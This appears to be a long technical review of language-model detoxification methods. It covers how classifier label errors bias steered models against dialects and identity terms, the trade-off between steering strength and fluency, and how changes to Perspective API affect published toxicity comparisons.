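*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measures both kinds of error in eleven languages. The test sentences are public, and native speakers wrote or checked most of them. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they mention a minority group or quote an insult to reject it. The hateful ones contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for an open toxicity classifier and two recent moderation models, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

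| Language | Classifier: false flags | Classifier: misses | Qwen3Guard: false flags | Qwen3Guard: misses | PolyGuard: false flags | PolyGuard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 42% | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 42% | 54% | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 44% | 52% | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% | 19% | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

These rates would be lower on ordinary text, since the test sentences are deliberately difficult. Sabadin and colleagues also used the two moderation models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a language model. Still, the differences between languages are large. If a developer trained a controller on Qwen3Guard's labels and these error rates applied, the effect could be calculated with the formula for label errors in the previous section. In English, a token that always leads to this kind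 of hateful text would keep about 12% of its weight relative to a perfectly safe token, while in Hindi it would keep about 96%, so the controller would do almost nothing about such text.

The Hindi row also shows why the false-flag rate alone is a poor measure of fairness. Qwen3Guard had its lowest false-flag rate in Hindi because it flagged little Hindi text of any kind.

### How unequal false flags change the output

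Suppose the base model is equally likely to continue a prompt in two ways, one leading to text in standard English and the other to text in a dialect. The two are equally clean, with R = 0.9, and the labelling classifier misses 20% of toxic texts in each. But it falsely flags 10% of the harmless texts in standard English and 40% of those in the dialect.

The controller then learns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56 for the dialect and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83 for standard English. The table shows how this changes the output.

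| Steering | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Correct values of R | 50% | 50% |
| Learned values | 60% | 40% |
| Learned values cubed | 77% | 23% |

The toxic share is the same in every row because both continuations are equally clean. Raising the steering strength to catch more abuse elsewhere therefore makes the dialect rarer here without making this output safer.

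The false-flag rates in the example are not extreme. Sap and colleagues measured rates of 46.3% for the dialect and 9.0% for White-aligned English with their first classifier. At those rates, and assuming the classifier misses no toxic text, the plain rule would cut the dialect's weight relative to White-aligned English by about 41%.

The controller's design can make the bias worse. TRACE multiplies one weight per word, so if six common dialect words each had a weight of 0.9, it would estimate that a text containing all six had a 53% chance of being non-toxic. Its reshaped labels would reduce this problem somewhat, because they rate texts with toxicity scores well below 0.57 as almost perfectly safe. They wouldn't help with a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday", which scored 0.95.

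### What detoxification did to GPT-2 Medium

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested for this kind of damage in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium:

- further training on non-toxic comments;
- PPLM;
- GeDi, with GPT-2 Small as the controller;
- filtering, which generated ten continuations and kept the one that PPLM's classifier scored as least toxic.

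All four used Civil Comments, a dataset of news comments rated by people. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic.

The first test measured how well the detoxified models predicted tweets that people had written. One set consisted of tweets in African-American English, each matched with an equivalent in White-aligned English. Another contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perspective API separated out the toxic tweets. Filtering was left out of this test because it doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities.

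Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, rose most on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on non-toxic ones. With PPLM, it increased 2.1-fold on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities.

The gap between the dialects widened as Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength. Without steering, GPT-2 Medium's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Under strong steering with GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high.

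Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge text generated by the models. Each prompt was the first half of a tweet, with 50 tweets per dialect, and the models added 30 tokens. Three workers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All the detoxified models produced less toxic but lower-quality text, and quality fell more after prompts in African-American English. GeDi continued one of those prompts with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Staying on topic was the biggest problem. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for topic only half as often after prompts in African-American English as after prompts in White-aligned English.

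The crowdworkers' ratings are important because perplexity is only a proxy for usefulness. It averages over tokens, which hides how the damage is distributed. PPLM increased perplexity about twice as much on minority mentions as on White-aligned English. In a 20-token tweet, an extra factor of two in perplexity could mean that every token lost half its probability, or that a single word became about a million times less likely. The model might still be useful in the second case, but not in the first, where it predicts every word badly.

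The experiment has other weaknesses:

- The methods learned from news comments, but Xu and colleagues tested them on tweets. They acknowledge that this probably caused some of the increase in perplexity. If African-American English is rarer in news comments than White-aligned English, the mismatch could also account for part of the gap.
- The tweets that mention minorities were not matched with the White-aligned ones, so the two sets may differ in subject and style as well.
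- GPT-2 Medium started out weaker on African-American English. Any disturbance might do more harm where a model is already weak, even if the labels are fair.
- Crowdworkers who don't speak a dialect may be poor judges of whether a continuation is fluent in it.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to biased labels. This is plausible, since all four methods used the same labelled comments and all did worse on the dialect. A direct test would be to correct the labels on those comments, repeat the experiment, and check whether the gap shrinks. They didn't run that test, so the results show that detoxification hurt the dialect more, but not how much of the difference came from the labels.

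### The same problem in filtered training data

Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect without a controller, when they filtered the web pages used to train their model. They measured loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Before filtering, the model's loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for female actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, yet filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans. This partly answers the objection that detoxification simply hurts whatever a model is already worst at.

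The unfiltered model already performed worse on African-American English, with a loss of 5.53 on tweets in that dialect compared with 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Only about 0.07% of the documents in the unfiltered collection were in African-American English.

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in both dialects as prompts and measured toxicity with Perspective API. The table compares the unfiltered model with the most heavily filtered one.

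| Model | Probability of toxicity, African-American English | Probability of toxicity, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Heavily filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The filtered model was less toxic after prompts in either dialect, but the relative gap in toxicity between the two grew. This gap may not be real, because human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects.

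Identity words also distort toxicity scores. Of the heavily filtered model's continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and Welbl and colleagues found that mentions of identity groups were disproportionately common among continuations wrongly flagged as toxic. A developer could therefore improve such a model's score just by making it stop mentioning gay people.

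A small change in loss doesn't rule out serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / n.

Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of the texts about female actors. Those texts could become up to 100 times rarer, but the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046, which raises perplexity by about 5%. A perfect controller produces the same distribution of texts as rejection with the filter, so the same kind of bias could barely show up in its perplexity. Counting how often the steered model writes about each group is a safer check.

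### Controllers trained on sampled text

Xu and colleagues trained GeDi and PPLM on human-rated comments, while Welbl and colleagues used classifier scores to select training documents. No published study seems to have measured the effects on each group when a controller learns from a classifier's labels for the base model's own continuations. Developers have trained TRACE and LTLA in this way, but the published toxicity results cover all prompts together. In their 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues warn that detoxification can suppress dialects and identity-related language, still citing the two 2021 studies.

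The bias probably carries over to the controller, because the classifier's false flags become labels in the controller's training data. The controller therefore learns both the raters' misjudgements and the classifier's tendency to treat identity words as signs of abuse. But the size of the effect might differ for two reasons.

An identity word such as "gay" may occur mostly in insults in a collection of comments, but mostly in harmless sentences when a base model continues ordinary web text. If the classifier labelled those harmless sentences correctly, a controller trained on the labels would learn that the word is usually safe. Whether this happens depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags the base model's text, which a developer can measure.

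Dialects, on the other hand, may hardly appear in the model's continuations. If the base model wrote African-American English as rarely as it occurred in the web pages Welbl and colleagues studied, about seven of 10,000 continuations would be in the dialect. How the controller treated the dialect would then depend on what it learned from other texts, such as swearing in standard English. Prompts in the dialect would produce more examples, but also more text wrongly labelled toxic unless someone corrected the labels.

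TRACE at least makes part of the problem easy to inspect. A developer can look up its weights for "gay", "Muslim" or common dialect words and compare them with the weights for "straight", "Christian" or standard equivalents. A neural controller doesn't have a single weight for each word, so the developer has to test its behaviour.

### How well the remedies work

Changing the instructions for raters changes their labels. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet for each set of instructions. Workers rated whether each tweet could offend anyone on a scale from 0 to 1. For tweets in African-American English, the average rating was 0.55 with the ordinary instructions. It was 0.44 both among workers who were told the dialect and among those who were asked to consider the author's likely race.

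This is a substantial change for a simple intervention, but the experiment can't show that the new ratings are more accurate, because there were no ratings by speakers of the dialect to compare them with. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white. For a base model's output, it makes sense to tell raters about the dialect but not about the author's race, since the text has no human author.

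Toxicity labels also depend on who the raters are. Sabadin and colleagues cite later research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring raters who speak the dialect is therefore probably better than only warning other raters about it.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that contained the overrepresented identity words, and treated all of them as non-toxic. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were non-toxic. They also matched the passages to the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

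They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". For each word, they measured how far its false-positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the differences.

| Training data | Sum of differences in false-flag rates | Sum of differences in miss rates | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
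| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With 4,620 random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With 4,620 selected passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, hardly changed, so the remedy barely reduced accuracy. The random passages didn't help, so the choice of passages mattered, not just the extra data. But about 71% of the original disparity in false flags remained, and template sentences are much simpler than real ones.

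Adding more of the base model's harmless continuations wouldn't have the same effect on a controller, because the labelling classifier would flag many of them too, so someone has to correct the labels. If 200 of 10,000 continuations mention a minority group and the classifier flags 40% of those, people only have to check 80. They should also check flagged texts that don't mention a group. In the two-way example, removing every false flag for the dialect alone would raise its learned value to 0.92, above the 0.83 for standard English, and the controller would slightly favour the dialect.

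A developer could instead correct the controller's estimates using each group's error rates. Subtracting the miss rate is enough when both groups have the same false-flag rate. Here those rates differ, and subtracting the miss rate alone turns 0.83 and 0.56 into 0.63 and 0.36, which lowers the dialect's share further, from 40% to 36%. The full correction also divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.7 for standard English and 0.4 for the dialect. This restores 0.9 for both. To apply it, the software has to recognise the dialect from an unfinished text, and if it makes a mistake, it will apply the wrong correction.

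Other researchers have tried to remove the bias from the classifier itself. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report that classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic. One of their remedies, blindness, stops the classifier from using the identity word. This works when the word makes no difference, but some insults can't be recognised without knowing which group they target. Blindness also doesn't help with dialects, which don't depend on a short list of words. Xu and colleagues judged the debiasing methods of the time far from perfect, citing *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021).

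Explaining the issue to a language model that labels texts takes less effort, but it hasn't worked well so far. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions.

Raising the classifier's threshold for a dialect reduces false flags but, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, also lets through more of the abuse aimed at its speakers. The most promising approach for a controller is probably to have raters who know the dialect correct the labels by hand, and to steer no more strongly than necessary. No one has tested this combination on a steered model.

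### Auditing a controller by group

An audit should begin with the labelling classifier. The developer collects continuations from the base model for each dialect, language or group of interest, has people who know the dialect or language label them, and calculates the false-flag and miss rates separately. Both rates are necessary because a classifier that flags almost nothing in a language would look fair if only false flags were counted, even though it misses most of the toxic text.

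Small samples can suggest bias where none exists. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier has the same 10% error rate for each of ten groups, a test with 100 texts per group will show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups. With 400 texts per group, the average gap is still 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. If the error rate is normally 10%, about 200 texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These sample sizes apply separately to harmless and toxic texts, and toxic texts in a rare dialect may be hard to find.

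Swapping identity words in otherwise identical sentences, as Garg and colleagues do, takes much less work. It quickly reveals crude errors but provides little evidence of how the classifier handles real text.

Accuracy within each group can also be misleading. Dixon and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier separates toxic from harmless comments equally well within each of three groups (AUC 0.93) but scores all comments about one group higher. To expose this, they mix the comments about each group with an equal number drawn from all groups. The AUC is then 0.79 for the group with higher scores and 0.84 for the other two. Such mixed comparisons matter most for a controller, because it has to choose between continuations that may mention different groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019)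 introduces further measures that don't depend on a threshold, along with a large set of online comments for such tests.

The developer should then test the steered model, because the steering strength and the controller's design can increase the classifier's bias. The test needs matched prompts in different dialects and prompts that mention different groups neutrally. The base model continues each prompt without steering and with steering at several strengths. People who know the dialect judge whether the continuations are toxic, make sense and stay on topic, without knowing which ones were steered. The developer also counts how often the harmless continuations keep the dialect or mention the group.

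The important figure is how much steering changes each result, because the base model may already treat the groups differently. In the two-way example, steering lowers the dialect's share from 50% to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop requires just under 400 independent continuations with steering and as many without.

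## Setting the strength and measuring the result

Stronger steering lowers a controller's toxicity score, but each further reduction harms fluency more and is less likely to reflect a real drop in abuse. Published scores are also hard to compare because most come from Perspective API, whose developers retrained its model without version numbers. They will shut the API down on 31 December 2026.

### What extra strength costs

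Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with TRACE, which uses a hidden Markov model to look ahead, and tested it on 10,000 prompts. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.187, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5. They then strengthened the steering by transforming TRACE's estimates during generation. This lowered expected maximum toxicity to 0.163 and the probability of toxicity from 0.026 to 0.016, but raised perplexity to 29.8. TRACE without the transformation reduced expected maximum toxicity by about 0.10 for each point of added perplexity, while the transformation reduced it further by only about 0.01 per point.

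The transformation uses the same formula that Weng and colleagues apply to the training labels. It raises the odds of a non-toxic ending, R / (1 − R), to a power b, and an optional shift multiplies them by a constant. When Weng and colleagues increased b from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell and perplexity rose.

Without the shift, b = 1.8 leaves an estimate of 0.5 unchanged and lowers an estimate of 0.1 to about 0.019, so the ratio between them grows from 5 to about 27. For two safe tokens with estimates of 0.99 and 0.90, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.02. The transformation therefore mainly penalizes dangerous tokens, while a plain power of R would also widen the gap between safe ones.

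The transformation also makes the steering stricter after a risky word. TRACE's estimate includes the weights of the tokens already written, which cancel under the plain rule but not after the transformation. If earlier words have cut every estimate to a fifth, the same two safe tokens differ by a factor of 1.22.

Deng and Raffel published a longer series of strengths for RAD, which adds a small model's score to the logits. These are the results for GPT-2 Large with 20 candidate tokens per step:

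| Strength β | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.5 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.1 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 15.9 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.78 |

Raising the strength from 10 to 100 lowers expected maximum toxicity by 0.117 and raises perplexity by about one point. Raising it further to 300 lowers expected maximum toxicity by another 0.049 but adds about six points of perplexity. A strength near 100 looks sensible here, since only 0.5% of prompts still produce a continuation that Perspective API classifies as toxic.

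The effect of a given steering strength depends on the base model. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a strength of 100 lowered expected maximum toxicity only from 0.337 to 0.232. A strength of 500 lowered it to 0.133, but perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6 and the score for distinct pairs dropped from 0.80 to 0.70. Developers therefore have to test a range of strengths on each base model, using prompts set aside for the purpose. Strong steering also makes some dialects rarer, so the lowest toxicity score shouldn't be the target.

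### When low perplexity is a bad sign

A steered model sometimes has lower perplexity than its base model. This is often a sign that the text has become repetitive rather than better, because a language model gives a phrase higher probability once it has appeared in the text.

Suppose every token of a 20-token text has a probability of 0.04. The perplexity is then 25. If the text instead repeats its first five tokens three times, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity drops to about 3.8, even though the text is much worse. The distinct score for single words is only 0.25, because the text contains just five different words. Low perplexity together with low diversity is a warning sign. A model that gives nearly the same polite answer every time also shows this combination, because researchers count distinct n-grams over all 25 continuations of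 a prompt.

Weng and colleagues found this pattern with DPO, which fine-tunes the base model on pairs of better and worse texts. DPO lowered GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 25.6 to 21.6 and the score for distinct pairs from 0.87 to 0.76. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more continuations, was 52.1 for the base model, 52.5 for TRACE and 39.5 for DPO. If these figures are in natural-log units for 20 tokens, the base model's uncertainty at each step was about that of a choice among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens, and DPO's was about that of a choice among seven.

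The evidence is weaker for two other methods whose perplexity Weng and colleagues cross out as suspiciously low. PPO and Quark, which use reinforcement learning to train the base model towards low toxicity scores, have perplexities of 14.3 and 12.5. Weng and colleagues copied both figures from an earlier paper and compared them with their own 25.6 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel list the same two figures next to a perplexity of 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2 Large. By that comparison, PPO and Quark raised perplexity by about 26% and 10%. Both scored 0.80 for distinct pairs rather than 0.85, a mild loss.

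The same base model has a perplexity of 25.6 in one paper and 11.3 in the other. The reason isn't clear, but sampling settings can have a large effect. At a strength of 10, RAD's perplexity was 12.5 with 20 candidate tokens and 16.9 with 50. Perplexities are comparable only if the same researchers measured them with the same settings.

### How strong steering exploits a classifier's errors

A controller that follows a classifier's scores also reproduces the classifier's mistakes, and those mistakes affect the text more as the strength increases. Beyond some point, the classifier's score can keep improving while the text gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

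Suppose 90% of a base model's texts are harmless and score 0.90 for non-toxicity. Another 7% are openly abusive and score 0.10. The remaining 3% are veiled insults in very polite language, which the classifier mistakenly scores at 0.99. The controller multiplies each text's probability by its score raised to the power of the strength.

| Strength | Average toxicity score | Texts that are really toxic |
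|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.103 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 0.097 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.093 | 8.0% |
| 20 | 0.084 | 18.3% |

Mild steering removes the open abuse, so both the classifier's toxicity score and the actual toxicity fall. After that, steering can lower the score further only by replacing harmless texts with veiled insults. The average score falls at every step, so a developer who looks only at the classifier would choose the strongest setting, which is the worst in the table.

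The reversal happens only if the classifier scores some abuse as safer than ordinary text. If it gave the veiled insults 0.90, the same as harmless texts, stronger steering would stop helping but would leave their share at about 3.2%. Classifiers probably make both kinds of mistake, because their scores depend heavily on certain words. An insult without those words could easily score as safer than a harmless sentence that contains one.

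Choosing between finished texts carries the same risk. If software generates 25 texts from this base model and keeps the one with the best score, it will return a veiled insult whenever the 25 include one, which happens 53% of the time. If it instead returns the first text that scores at least 0.5, it will return a veiled insult 3.2% of the time. Using a threshold avoids relying on small score differences between acceptable texts, where the classifier's errors do the most harm. Developers who want to steer strongly therefore have a reason to use hard labels, or soft labels reshaped to be almost hard.

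The classifier's own scores can't show where the turning point is. Both Weng et al. and Deng and Raffel varied the steering strength, but they measured toxicity with Perspective API, so their results can't show whether the strongest settings went too far. Checking that requires human raters or an automated judge whose errors differ from the classifier's.

### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of text from their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They tested versions with filtered training data, steering with PPLM, rejection of toxic outputs, and combinations of these.

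For each version, Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations of RealToxicityPrompts prompts, which were longer than the usual 20 tokens. A random sample would have contained very few texts with high scores, so they included more of those and weighted the averages to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt, choosing between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and counted both toxic categories as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

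The raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The agreement score was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 over all versions, so raters disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance. Welbl and colleagues note that earlier studies of toxicity found similar agreement. With this much disagreement, three ratings per text are enough to estimate average toxicity over hundreds of texts, but not to determine whether a particular text is toxic.

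With few exceptions, versions of the model with lower average Perspective API scores also received lower average toxicity ratings from people. This is good evidence that detoxification works and that the automatic score can distinguish weak methods from strong ones. Raters also noticed little damage to the text. The versions differed from the unmodified model by at most 1% in how often raters found the text comprehensible, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency with the prompt.

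High scores became much less reliable, however. Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations Perspective API scored above 0.75, people considered fewer toxic as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these high scores were false positives.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that before detoxification, 4% of texts are toxic and flagged, and 1% are harmless and flagged. Detoxification cuts the first figure to 0.2% and the second to 0.5%. The flagged share drops from 5% to 0.7%, and people see much less toxicity, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 80% to 29%. Average scores remain useful for comparing an unsteered model with a steered one, but they are little help in judging which of two strongly detoxified models is better.

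The usual metrics magnify the judge's mistakes because they depend on the highest of 25 scores. If a model never wrote anything toxic but the judge wrongly flagged 1% of its texts, its measured probability of toxicity would still be 1 − 0.99^25, or about 0.22. A false-flag rate of only 0.1% would give 0.025, close to TRACE's score of 0.026. TRACE's remaining flags could therefore be mostly toxic texts or mostly mistakes, and people would have to read the flagged texts to find out.

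Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering already low toxicity scores further would make text seem less toxic to people. It might only add to the side effects.

### When the labelling classifier is also the judge

If the classifier that labelled the training texts also judges the output, it will miss the same kinds of abuse that it mislabelled as harmless in training. In the earlier example of a classifier that misses 20% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a perfect controller lowers the toxic share from 34% to about 10%. The same classifier would flag 0% of the output, because the controller produces only texts that the classifier labels harmless. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag about 17%, which overestimates the toxic share but shows that the output needs further checking.

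TRACE and its successor, LTLA, both have this problem because Perspective API labelled their training texts and also scored their output. DExperts and RAD were trained on human ratings, so Perspective API is a more independent measure of their results. However, Jigsaw collected those ratings and probably used similar ones to train Perspective API.

Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity throughout toxicity research. Researchers used Perspective API to label datasets, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective API to grade the models. A model that has inherited Perspective API's errors does well because the test contains the same errors. Hartmann and colleagues name DExperts as an example, which seems to be a mistake because it was trained on comments rated by humans, but their description fits TRACE.

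Weng and colleagues did add a second judge. They showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a prompt with all 25 continuations and asked it to rate the whole set from 1 to 5 on three qualities. A higher rating is better. The ratings for Gemma-2B were as follows:

| Quality | Without steering | TRACE | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | 4.39 | 4.69 | 4.65 |
| Fluency | 3.76 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| Diversity | 2.93 | 2.94 | 2.86 |

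This supports the main result, since a judge that wasn't used in training also rated TRACE's text less toxic than the base model's. TRACE's lead over DPO is only 0.04, and Weng and colleagues don't report how uncertain the ratings are. One rating for 25 texts may also miss a single highly toxic one, which expected maximum toxicity is designed to detect.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also judged DPO's text more fluent than that of the other two and only slightly less varied. This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' view that DPO's low perplexity means unnatural text. Either GPT-4o-mini fails to detect repetition across a set of texts, or readers would notice the repetition less than one would expect from the n-gram counts.

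Troshin and colleagues also checked their controllers with a second classifier, whose parameters are public. The ranking was the same as with Perspective API. This supports their conclusion that the fast version of RAD matches the slow one, though two classifiers of online comments may make the same mistakes.

### Reading TRACE's comparison table

Weng and colleagues compare TRACE with nine other methods on GPT-2 Large. Two of the nine, DAPT and PPLM, appear to make the model more toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is 0.385 without steering, 0.428 with DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic text, and 0.520 with PPLM.

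Weng and colleagues measured the unsteered model themselves but copied the scores for PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, so the scores come from different years. In that paper, unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.527, so PPLM's 0.520 was a tiny improvement.

Perspective API had changed, so Deng and Raffel rescored most of the older outputs in May and June 2023. The PPLM texts must be the same in both papers, because their perplexity and diversity are identical.

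| Method | Expected maximum toxicity in 2021 | Scored again in 2023 | In TRACE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.520 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.428 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.363 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.314 |

The change in Perspective API explains almost all of the discrepancy. The unsteered model's score in the TRACE paper almost equals the 2023 score, so the third column is the fairer comparison for TRACE. Old scores can't be converted into new ones with a single factor, because the drop ranged from 27% to 37%.

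With the 2023 scores, TRACE's lead over DExperts nearly disappears. Without the transformation during generation, TRACE has a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity (0.187 against 0.201) but a slightly higher probability of toxicity (0.026 against 0.021). With the transformation, TRACE does better on both measures. TRACE still clearly beats GeDi, so the results still support the finding that an exact calculation with a simple classifier can outperform a more complex model.

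The TRACE table omits two strong competing methods. RAD reached a toxicity score of 0.148 at a strength of 100. Rectification, which lowers the probability of tokens according to the risk that they lead to toxic text, scored 0.180. TRACE adds much less computation to GPT-2 Large than RAD does, but RAD's published results contradict the claim that TRACE has the lowest toxicity of any method.

Another reason the comparison with PPO and Quark is uncertain is that Deng and Raffel kept the old scores for these two methods. They did this because both methods had optimised the base model against Perspective API, and a different version of the API would have produced a different model. Quark's old score is 0.196. If it fell by the same proportion as the others, it would be between about 0.12 and 0.14, which is lower than TRACE's 0.163. This is only an extrapolation, but it means Quark might have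 the better score. The comparison with DPO is the most reliable in the table because Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves. It scored 0.180, with the same probability of toxicity as TRACE without the transformation.

PPLM's results also depend on who sets it up. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues found that it lowered the expected maximum toxicity of a smaller GPT-2 from 0.51 to 0.32 on non-toxic prompts. A year later, Liu and colleagues' version had almost no effect on GPT-2 Large. The difference in model size might contribute, but a copied baseline can also be weak because nobody tuned it well.

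### A mislabelled column in LTLA's results

Yidou-Weng and colleagues give two toxicity figures for each method, under the headings "Max tox" and "Avg tox". For unsteered GPT-2 Large, these are 0.385 and 0.254. The TRACE paper has the same numbers, but there the second is the probability of toxicity, so the "Avg tox" heading is wrong. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also mislabel this measure in their text, where they describe a fall from 0.254 to 0.015 as a reduction in average toxicity in one place and in maximum toxicity in another.

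The figure of 0.254 means that about a quarter of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, not that a typical continuation scored 0.254. If all prompts were equally risky, roughly 1.2% of continuations would be toxic. Under the same assumption, LTLA lowered that rate to about 0.06%. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152, a proportionally smaller drop than the one from 0.254 to 0.015.

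The "Max tox" and "Avg tox" columns seem to be swapped for Qwen2-VL, the model that describes images. Without steering, "Max tox" is 0.087 and "Avg tox" is 0.249, but an average can't exceed a maximum. Steering probably lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188 and the probability of toxicity from 0.087 to 0.064.

LTLA's improvement over TRACE is also too small to be sure of. The probability of toxicity is 0.015 with LTLA and 0.016 with TRACE. With 10,000 prompts each, the standard error of the difference would be almost 0.002, which is larger than the difference.

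### How Perspective API changed

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much the changes affected published results. In February 2023 they rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences. The top quarter of the score range had held 25,000 sentences in 2020 and now held 5,228, while the bottom quarter had grown to 48,600. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.

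Many of the changes in Perspective API's scores were corrections. In 2020, it gave "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" a toxicity score of 0.87, and in 2023 it gave the same sentence 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some of the toxicity reported in the 2020 and 2021 results therefore came from false positives. The newer version also detected unusual spellings and compounds of swear words that the older one had missed.

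The changes also altered rankings. HELM, a public benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in November 2022, included toxicity scores for 37 language models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs had changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a 2022 detoxification method, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts within months of its acceptance at a conference. The UDDIA paper had compared the method with baseline scores copied from 2021. When the baselines were rescored too, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than it had before, and DAPT looked better.

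Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. The prompts are still split into toxic and non-toxic by scores from the 2020 version, so the toxic group includes about 10,000 prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic. These prompts lower the group's measured toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored and regrouped the prompts, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts.

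Even results from the same version of Perspective API may not be comparable. HELM uses 5 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which tends to lower the highest score for each prompt. It also uses the score that Perspective API returns for the first section of a text, not the score for the whole text.

Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce all of them. Users couldn't request an older version, so a researcher who wanted a fair comparison needed the original texts, which many papers don't release.

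### What the closure leaves behind

Once Perspective API closes, researchers can no longer resolve the remaining disagreements between published results by rescoring the outputs with it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 compared it with other systems, and 18 were critiques.

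Hartmann and colleagues released 5.9 million scores, which preserve part of the record. The release contains identifiers but not the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets, and some social network posts may no longer be available. The release also can't provide a Perspective score for a new controller's output.

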